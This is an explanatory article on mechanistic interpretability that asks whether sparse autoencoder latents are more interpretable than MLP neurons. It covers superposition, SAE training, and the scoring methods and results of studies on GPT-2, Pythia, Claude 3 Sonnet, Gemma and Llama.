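# Are sparse autoencoder latents more interpretable than neurons?

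## Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by working out what each of its parts does. Researchers first have to decide what counts as a part, and for language models the two main candidates are neurons and latents. A neuron is a unit of the network itself. A latent is a unit of a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers train to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from pieces they hope will be easier to interpret.

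A model computes with its neurons, so describing a neuron describes the model itself. A latent belongs to an approximation, which takes computing power to train and always misses something. Those drawbacks are worth accepting if neurons are hard to interpret, and for some years most of the field believed they were. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI reported that latents were much more interpretable than neurons, even when it kept only the most active neurons on each token. Work in 2026 reopened the question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and late that year the interpretability company Goodfire argued for interpreting neurons directly.

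### What a neuron computes

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Within each layer, the attention mechanism moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. The MLP's hidden units are the neurons.

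In the plain version of an MLP, neuron $i$ has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}^{(i)}$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$, each as long as the residual stream. The neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the incoming vector $x$, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(w_{\text{in}}^{(i)} \cdot x + b_i)$$

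The number $a_i$ is the neuron's activation. The layer adds $\sum_i a_i\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ to the residual stream. The output vector is fixed after training, so a neuron always changes the residual stream along the same line, and only the size of the change depends on the text.

Many current models, Llama among them, use a gated design with the name SwiGLU. Here a neuron has two input vectors instead of one, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives its activation as

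$$a_i = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}^{(i)} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smoothed ReLU that stays close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron activates much at all, and the other factor controls how much and with which sign. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the other is −2, Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7. If the gate's dot product is −3 instead, Swish gives about −0.14 and the activation is only about +0.3.

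A neuron with a strongly negative activation still adds its output vector, but in reverse, and this can be its useful function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its output vector. Anyone who looked only at the positive activations would miss this behavior.

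Below, "neuron" means one of these MLP units, with its activation read after the nonlinearity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's main experimental paper on the subject, uses the word the same way.

### Why the neuron axes are special

The activations in a layer form a point in a high-dimensional space, and any set of axes can be used to describe that point. The neurons are one such set, but they are not necessarily a better choice than a rotated set.

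The nonlinearity gives a reason to look at individual neurons first. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees to get (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

The residual stream has hardly any such anchor. Layers write to it by addition and read from it through matrices of weights, so one could rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it, and have a model with the same behavior and entirely different coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make this argument with word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. They call a set of axes that the architecture singles out a *privileged basis*, and count transformer MLPs as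 having one and the residual stream as lacking one. (The residual stream's axes are not perfectly arbitrary in practice, since details of normalization and training can treat coordinates separately.)

This affects which comparisons are informative. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment, and found the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. Latents did substantially better than single coordinates of the residual stream. This is a fair result about SAEs, but there was little reason to expect a residual-stream coordinate to be meaningful, and the result is not evidence against neurons.

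However, a privileged basis only encourages features to align with neurons. This makes it reasonable to ask what a given neuron represents, but the neuron may not have a simple meaning.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its neurons also pass a weighted sum through a ReLU, though they are not transformer MLP units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of them responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate this neuron as strongly as possible show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element, such as a shape shared by cats and cars.

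A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is *polysemantic*. Connections between polysemantic units are even harder to interpret than the units themselves. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which can't be considered separately.

Olah and colleagues also found a car detector in one layer of the same network, a neuron that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal was spread over several neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs. They called this *superposition* and guessed that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog was there as long as the two rarely appear together. Cammarata, a co-author of that paper, has since withdrawn this interpretation, writing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that no later neuron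 reads out the supposed car combination.

As a general hypothesis, superposition holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case has three concepts and two dimensions. Call the concepts cat, car and violin. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit at equal angles of 120 degrees:

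- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- violin: (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored vector for a scene is the sum of the directions of the concepts in it. Taking the dot product of this vector with a concept's direction, then applying ReLU, reads that concept back.

| In the scene | Stored vector | Raw readings (cat, car, violin) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
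| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 readings in the top row are *interference*, meaning that a cat also registers as a negative amount of car and of violin. ReLU sets these negative readings to zero, so a concept that appears alone is recovered perfectly. Two concepts at once are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often concepts coincide. If each appears independently in one scene out of a hundred, about 3 scenes in 100 contain at least one concept and only about 3 in 10,000 contain two or more.

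Polysemanticity appears in the columns of numbers. The first coordinate is positive for cats and equally negative for cars and violins, so nobody could give it a sensible name, even though each of the three directions stands for a single concept.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find arrangements like this one. They took synthetic vectors $x$ of "features", most of them zero at any given time, compressed them into fewer dimensions with a matrix, $h = Wx$, and trained the network to reconstruct them as $\text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were. When they were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

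The nonlinearity makes the difference. Without the ReLU, the error splits roughly into two sums, here for equally important features:

$$\sum_i (1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. The left sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right sum charges for every overlap. For three equally important features in two dimensions, dropping one costs 1. The unit-length triangle costs 1.5, and even after shrinking its arrows to the best length it only gets down to 1, so the extra feature buys nothing. With a ReLU, negative interference is free whenever a single feature is active, and the triangle wins once features are sparse enough.

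Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes from their toy models to real networks. Language models have many more dimensions, which helps the superposition hypothesis a lot, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the squeezed vector $h$ in the basic toy model passes through no nonlinearity, so it looks more like a residual stream than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues did get small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, so the idea is not limited to storage. Still, one can accept superposition in the residual stream and doubt it in MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026) takes this position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

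### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts do lie along overlapping directions, interpreting individual coordinates is a mistake, and we should look for the directions instead. We knew the directions in the triangle example in advance, but in a language model we have only activation vectors. An SAE is a method for guessing the directions from those vectors.

Gao and colleagues write the standard version as an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of latents $z$, and a decoder, which tries to turn the list back into $x$:

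$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

There are usually many more latents than entries in $x$. Each latent has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a sum of directions weighted by how active their latents are. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

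The left term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right term penalizes the sum of the latents' sizes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers want a low L0, which is the average number of units active on one token, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum instead. Besides switching some latents off, this penalty shrinks all the active ones toward zero.

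The TopK variant drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction alone. It computes $z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others, so L0 is $k$.

As an example, a tiny SAE has three latents, and its encoder and decoder both use the cat, car and violin directions. Its $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero and each entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ is −0.2. For the activation vector (−0.9, 1.5), the dot products with the three directions are −0.9, 1.75 and −0.85. Adding the bias gives −1.1, 1.55 and −1.05, and ReLU leaves (0, 1.55, 0). Only the car latent is active, so L0 on this token is 1, although both coordinates of the input are far from zero. The decoder returns 1.55 times the car direction, or (−0.77, 1.34), with a squared error of 0.04. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ doesn't subtract 0.2, so it keeps the full 1.75, and the decoder returns (−0.87,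 1.51), which is nearly exact.

The example gives the SAE the right directions. In practice, training has to find them, and an SAE can reach low error with few active latents without having found them. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible vector its own latent, but it would explain nothing. Some latents also die during training, meaning that they never activate again. In runs without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents die.

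SAEs also leave out part of the model's activations. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even if a latent is clear, much of what the model was doing can be in the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

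L0 is awkward to compare between SAE latents and neurons. SAE latents are designed to be exactly zero when inactive. Swish is zero only when its input is exactly zero, so practically every SwiGLU neuron is active on every token, most of them weakly. The experimenter must decide whether to count the weak activations, and that choice can change how interpretable neurons look.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

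The word covers at least three different properties.

Often a unit is called interpretable when someone can look at passages that activate it and recognize what they share. This test is quick, but it is easy to judge too generously. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation that it activates on every "stop" sounds right and earned a high score on an earlier automated measure, but it is wrong for most occurrences of the word.

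In a more demanding sense, a unit is interpretable if a short description predicts its activations on text the describer has not seen. The description must cover the cases where the unit activates and exclude those where it does not. Large comparisons tend to use this sense because language models can write and test thousands of such descriptions.

In the third sense, a unit is interpretable if one can understand its effect on the model's output, which the first two senses do not cover. A unit can be much easier to interpret in this sense than in the other two, as the "John" neuron shows. Shone and Dunlap note that the automated description of when it activates never mentions John, and its activations on a password cracker and a Gospel look like a textbook case of polysemanticity. Yet its contribution to the output is a single effect that is easy to state. Tigges and colleagues go further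 and mainly study a neuron's computational function. They treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary, because whether two texts count as similar depends on where one draws the boundary of a concept.

The measures can move in opposite directions. When Gao and colleagues let more latents be active at once, explanations based on token patterns got worse, but switching off a single latent affected fewer output tokens. A more concentrated effect is not necessarily one we understand, but scores for descriptions of the input would not detect this change in the output.

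## The first comparisons, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can interpret a neuron by reading the passages that activate it, but a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2. The early comparisons of neurons with SAE latents used their method of scoring descriptions, though the paper itself did not compare the two.

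### Simulation scoring

The method tests whether a model that has only the description can predict the neuron's activations. It has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on a large collection of text and record the neuron's activation on every token. For GPT-2 XL this was 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each.
2. Show the explainer, here GPT-4, the five excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, with the activations written next to the tokens as small whole numbers. Ask it for a short description.
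3. Give the description, and nothing else about the neuron, to a model that acts as the simulator. It predicts an activation for every token of some other excerpts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the score.

For example, suppose the description is "legal terms" and the text is "the judge ate before the trial". The simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 8. If the true activations are 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 3, the correlation is 0.92, although the prediction for "trial" is far too high. If the neuron also responds to food, and its activation on "ate" is 9 instead of 0, the same predictions score only 0.49. A neuron with several unrelated meanings will usually score badly, because a short description tends to cover just one of them.

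According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. The "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

A neuron can score low for reasons other than being polysemantic. The description may be poor: GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores rose when it revised its descriptions after looking for counterexamples. A neuron could also represent a single concept that nobody has a word for. Another limitation is that the descriptions cover only which input text activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might help capitalize the next word or count sentences. The description "activates on periods" would score well in either case.

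Even descriptions with high scores were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly, checking whether a neuron activates on all the strings that fit its description and on no others. For the 0.6% of neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50 (a perfect match would score 1 on both). The tests also found little or no evidence that these neurons played the causal role their descriptions suggested.

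Part of the trouble is the text chosen for step 3. Many units are active so rarely that a few random excerpts would never activate them, so experimenters usually mix random excerpts with ones that activate the unit strongly. This mixture rarely exposes a description that is too broad, like the one for Bills and colleagues' "don't stop" neuron, because the neuron's strongest excerpts all contain "stop" and the random ones hardly ever do. EleutherAI later criticized simulation scoring for this bias toward recall and used two other tests, detection and fuzzing, in its own comparison.

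Bills and colleagues also searched for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that would get high scores. The directions they found in layer 10 averaged 0.718, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). The search selected for high scores, so finding some is unsurprising, but it showed that directions with good descriptions existed in a layer where researchers had only examined neurons. An SAE also finds directions, but its training doesn't use interpretability scores, so its latents could be a fairer test.

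### 512 neurons and 4,096 latents

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic compared SAE latents with neurons in a deliberately small model. They trained a transformer with one layer and 512 ReLU neurons, then trained SAEs on the activations of those neurons. They mostly studied an SAE with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron. (They call latents "features", as many papers do.) The latents and neurons describe the same 512 activations, so neither had the advantage of coming from a more interpretable part of the model.

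One of the latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron responds to Arabic in this way. Bricken and colleagues looked through the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found only one piece of Arabic. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who studied only the model's neurons would probably never learn that it has a direction for Arabic.

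They chose this latent because Arabic is easy to detect automatically, so it tells us little about typical latents. For those, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without being told which was which. He formed an interpretation of each unit and scored it on this rubric:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
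| Whether the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| Whether the output tokens that the unit promotes fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects differ clearly in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens can't earn the extra point. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations and others at weaker ones, so Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, sampled from all of them, and had Jermyn score each interval separately.

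He scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the typical neuron represented. The gap is too large to be plausibly explained by noise in one person's ratings. The blinding may have been weaker than it sounds, since a researcher who knows both kinds of unit might well recognize a latent from its activations. But a bias toward latents wouldn't easily explain a median of 0 for neurons.

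Automated scoring gave the same result, with latents scoring significantly higher than neurons. Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, described each unit from 49 examples and then predicted its activations on about 60 new ones, each nine tokens long. These examples also covered the whole activation range. Claude then used the same descriptions to try to tell the output tokens each unit promotes from random ones. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where random guessing would give 50%. This is a modest test of a unit's effect on the output, which predicting activations does not measure.

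Before the rating started, Bricken and colleagues left out 168 latents that were never active and 292 that were active on less than one token in a million, together about 11% of the total. They say that almost none of the very rare latents are interpretable. Leaving them out is reasonable if one wants to know whether an SAE contains good units, but it gave the latents an advantage in the comparison, because nobody removed the worst 11% of the neurons. The SAE also missed some of what the MLP layer does. When its reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides.

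Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher from outside Anthropic, repeated the work on another one-layer model and also found many interpretable latents. He also checked how many neurons it took to describe each latent's direction well. One neuron was enough for 4% of the latents, and another 4% needed between two and ten. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons, so most latents did not correspond to single neurons or even small groups of them.

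### What "neuron basis" meant in the residual stream

At about the same time, a group with members at EleutherAI compared latents with several other sets of directions in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results, and an earlier forum post from the same project gave preliminary ones. The group used simulation scoring, with GPT-4 as the explainer and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Scoring was expensive, so they sampled only 40 to 150 units of each kind in the post and 150 in the paper's main comparison.

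One alternative was random directions. Another was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation in the activations as possible. A third was independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are far from a bell curve, for example because they are usually small and occasionally very large. The last was the default basis, as the paper calls it. The post called it the "neuron basis", which has caused some confusion.

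The neuron basis, or default basis, consists of the individual coordinates of an activation vector. These coordinates are neurons if the vector comes from inside an MLP, after the nonlinearity. But Cunningham and colleagues made their main comparison in the residual stream, which has essentially no privileged basis. As expected, they found its axes no more interpretable than random directions. Their main result, that latents are more interpretable than the default basis, is therefore not evidence about MLP neurons.

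The latents' advantage in the residual stream also varied by layer. They scored far above the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they improved little on any of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that units in late layers may be best explained by their effect on the output, which is not part of the explainer's input. Even in an early layer, the scores were moderate. The first five latents of layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the one with the negative score had the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object".

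The forum post shows that a description can score well on a mixture of excerpts while identifying little more than the topic of a passage. In the residual stream, latents at first did no better than the axes when the test text mixed strongly activating excerpts with random ones, even though latents did better on each kind of excerpt alone. This happened because some axes have high values throughout an entire excerpt, for instance one full of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then separates the numerical excerpts from the others, which is enough for a high correlation over the whole mixture, but it predicts almost nothing about which tokens within an excerpt have higher values.

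The project tested real MLP neurons separately. In the post, 2,048 latents trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-70M scored higher for interpretability than that layer's 2,048 neurons, while PCA and ICA did not. The paper extends the test to the other MLP layers and calls the outcome a "mixed success". Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but a large share never activated. When an SAE had twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score.

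In these tests, having more units does not seem to be the main reason that latents are more interpretable than neurons, at least in a model this small. *Towards Monosemanticity* left that possibility open because it used eight latents for every neuron, so each latent could be narrower, and narrow units are easier to describe. In the post's MLP test, latents were more interpretable even though there were equal numbers of latents and neurons. In the residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues also trained SAEs with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions, and those latents were about as interpretable as the ones from larger SAEs.

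### Claude 3 Sonnet

Pythia-70M was tiny even in 2023, and it was not obvious that the earlier results would hold in a model people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model of early 2024. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute.

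This choice meant that an SAE might just be picking individual neurons back out of the residual stream, because every earlier MLP layer has added its neurons' output vectors to the stream by that point. If so, one could skip the SAE and read the neurons. To test this, Templeton and colleagues took a random set of latents from the smallest SAE and correlated each with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

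A neuron can have a low correlation with a latent and still be active every time the latent is. Suppose the neuron is active on ten times as many tokens overall. If both are rare and either on or off, their correlation is only about $\sqrt{1/10}$, or 0.32. But Templeton and colleagues also looked at what the best-matching neurons respond to, for a random set of latents, and found almost no resemblance. Together, the two checks make it unlikely that the typical latent is a copy of one neuron, but they leave open whether a handful of neurons together could do what a latent does.

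A neuron can be interpretable without matching any latent, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* also compared the two directly. The researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents by hand, and the neurons seemed significantly less interpretable, typically activating in several unrelated contexts. They then repeated the automated test from *Towards Monosemanticity* on 100 of each, using the newer Claude 3 Opus to write the descriptions and predict the activations. Latents again scored significantly higher on average.

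The last test measured specificity. Claude 3 Opus read passages on which a unit was active and rated how well the unit's description fit them, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Latents scored higher than neurons from the preceding layer. This test can detect a unit that activates on things its description leaves out, which is the usual symptom of polysemanticity, but it misses cases where a unit stays inactive on text it should respond to. Templeton and colleagues report that those cases were harder to measure.

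The comparison used random samples from a production model and applied the same automated tests to latents and neurons. However, it was less closely matched than the one in the one-layer model, because the latents and neurons came from different parts of the model. The residual stream halfway through Sonnet contains everything the earlier layers have written, including the results of attention, so some of the latents' advantage could come from this extra information. With a million latents, each could also be far more specialized than a neuron. The equal-sized test in Pythia-70M makes this less of a concern, but it provides little evidence about differences on this scale.

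### The difference in sparsity

In all these studies, latents and neurons also differed in how often they were active. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, an average of 88% of a latent's activations on random passages were exactly zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's. In Sonnet, fewer than 300 of the million or more latents were active on an average token, and Templeton and colleagues compared these latents with the model's unmodified neuron activations.

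This matters for interpretability because weak activations are usually harder to explain than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues saw this in their latents, whose lower activation intervals fit the interpretation less well than the upper ones. An SAE removes many weak activations automatically, because a latent's learned bias is almost always negative and the ReLU then turns small values into zero. A neuron in an ordinary model keeps more of them, and each counts as something the description failed to predict. Templeton and colleagues note that rounding a latent's small activations down to zero can make it more specific, with little harm to the reconstruction, but they did not try this on neurons.

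Latents might therefore score better because they point in better directions, or because they have a threshold that neurons lack. The first explanation would be evidence for superposition. If the threshold fully explained the difference, one could apply a threshold to the neurons instead of training an SAE.

Sparsity can also lower a unit's score. Bricken and colleagues tried weighting their test examples by how often each kind occurs in ordinary text. Latents are active so rarely that nearly all the weight then fell on passages where they were inactive, and even a few wrong predictions of activity greatly reduced a latent's score. Many latents' scores dropped close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. A difference in sparsity can therefore distort the comparison in either direction, depending on how the experimenter picks and weights the text.

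The forum post from Cunningham's project came closest to a proper control. It added a ReLU and a negative bias, proportional to the latents' bias, to neurons and random directions, and their scores rose slightly at most. Without their bias, the latents still scored higher than the neurons on mixed text but were nearly useless for predicting activations in random excerpts. This suggests that directions and thresholds both matter. However, the test covered only one layer of a very small model, and a proportional bias does not guarantee that the neurons are active as rarely as the latents.

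Cunningham and colleagues matched the number of active units for PCA and ICA by letting only a fixed number of directions be active on each token, equal to the average number of active latents. The difference in the number of active units explained at most a small fraction of the latents' lead over these baselines. They did not run the same comparison for MLP neurons, the only baseline whose axes have a special role in the architecture.

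There was also some reason to doubt that sparser neurons would be clean. Before settling on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues had tried training models whose neurons were rarely active together, to the point where usually only one was active at a time. Superposition is impossible in that extreme case, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy example. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three otherwise, for an average loss of

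$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, so training will favor it.

That argument concerns models trained to be sparse, where each neuron has to represent more. In an ordinary model, a neuron's meaning may be clear when it is strongly active and obscured only by its weak activations, so discarding those could make neurons much easier to interpret. None of these studies tested this by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and scoring them. EleutherAI added that test in 2024, using top-k sparsification.

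## EleutherAI's comparison across millions of latents

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a cheap, open-source pipeline that describes every latent of an SAE in words and tests the descriptions. The comparison with neurons takes up only a few sentences and one table. But it covers two modern models, uses the same explainer and scorer for latents and neurons, and removes the neurons' weak activations first.

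The models are Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained the Gemma SAEs on every layer of the model, as described in *Gemma Scope*. Each latent in these SAEs has its own learned threshold and is zero below it. EleutherAI trained its own SAEs for Llama.

### From passages to a description

Paulo and colleagues ran each model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. To describe a latent, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the active tokens and listed the activations after each passage. They gave these passages to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which generated a short description.

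The choice of passages can change the description a lot. One example is latent 209 in layer 8 of Gemma, from an SAE with 131,072 latents. When the explainer was given only the passages that activate this latent most strongly, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. A random sample of the latent's activations includes memory buffers and a buffer zone between Syria and Jordan, but also buffets, Civil War buffs, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon and Buffy, the television vampire slayer. From a sample like this, the explainer wrote a description in two parts, one about separation (buffers, zones, cushions) and one about colloquial words such as "buff" and "Buffy".

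To test a description, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages in which the latent is active and 100 in which it is not. They chose the active ones by ranking passages by how strongly the latent activates, dividing them into ten equal groups and taking ten from each, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. In the detection test, the scorer, again Llama 3.1 70B, reads the description and five passages at a time and picks the passages that should activate the latent. The score is the scorer's accuracy, and random guessing gives 0.5.

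The two-part description scored 0.93 on detection, and the one about buffers alone scored 0.74, or 148 correct answers out of 200. If the scorer rejected all 100 inactive passages, it recognized only 48 of the 100 active ones, as one would expect if the description fits the strongest activations but omits buffets and Buffy.

Even the better description seems to miss the main pattern. Nearly all the sampled passages contain the letters "buff", and a person would probably name that spelling as the pattern. One could call this latent polysemantic, since buffer zones and goalkeepers are unrelated, or say that it cleanly detects a string of letters, and a score of 0.93 is compatible with both interpretations.

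Sampling from all the activations can also lead to poor descriptions. Given such a sample for latent 293 in layer 32, the explainer wrote a vague description about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored 0.54 on detection. Using only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote that they were about food, often leftovers, and this description scored 0.89 over the whole activation range. A low score can therefore result from a poor description of an interpretable latent, and the same could be true of some low-scoring neurons.

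On average, sampling passages from the whole range of activations worked slightly better than using those with the strongest activations, and Paulo and colleagues used the whole range for their main results. Using a stronger explainer than Llama 3.1 70B made little difference. For latents of the large Gemma SAE, the median detection score was 0.74 with descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 with descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 with descriptions by a human. The score fell to 0.70 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

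### Five ways to score a description

In simulation scoring, a model predicts how active a unit is on every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that this is mostly unnecessary for a latent, because a latent is zero on almost all tokens and predicting whether it is active at all captures most of its variation. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that should separate active passages from inactive ones, and four of their five scores measure in different ways how well it does this.

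**Detection**, as above, works on whole passages. The scorer doesn't have to know which token activates the latent.

In **fuzzing**, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges from the latent's description whether those tokens activate it. If the description is "American football positions, specifically the tight end", the scorer should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked.

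Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree. Suppose a latent is active on the word "the" in legal contracts, and its description is "the word 'the'". The scorer will do well on fuzzing, because the correct marks are always on "the" and most wrong marks are on other words. It will do badly on detection, because most English passages of 32 tokens contain a "the". Comparing the two scores can show that a description identifies the right token but not the right context.

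**Surprisal** scoring measures whether the description helps a language model predict the passage. For a passage $x$ and a description $z$, the value of the description is

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is a fixed, uninformative description, "Various unrelated sentences". A description about tight ends should make a sentence about the player Rob Gronkowski less surprising, and do little for a sentence about *The Lord of the Rings*. The score is the probability that a random active passage gets a higher value than a random inactive one, so chance is again 0.5.

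**Embedding** scoring treats the description as a search query. A small model turns the description and the passages into vectors, and passages that activate the latent should be closer to the description than those that don't. This method needs the least compute, since the model has only 400 million parameters and writes no text.

**Intervention** scoring is about the effect of a latent on the model's output, which the other four ignore. Paulo and colleagues artificially increase a latent's activation and show an explainer, here Llama 3.1 8B, which next tokens become more likely. The explainer writes a description of the effect, for example "numbers". On other prompts, the model then writes up to eight tokens with the latent increased and up to eight without. The score is

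$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the latent increased}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

where a scorer model supplies the probabilities of the description $z$. A positive score means that the altered text makes the description more plausible. The size of the increase matters, because a strong enough push can make a model produce the same few words every time, which is easy to describe and not very informative. So Paulo and colleagues compare interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

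On this test, latents scored higher than the units of a randomly initialized SAE, and their own descriptions scored higher than descriptions taken from other latents. Scores were also higher in later layers. In layer 32 of Gemma, latents' intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with their fuzzing scores, which suggests that some latents with poor descriptions of their input have effects that are easy to describe.

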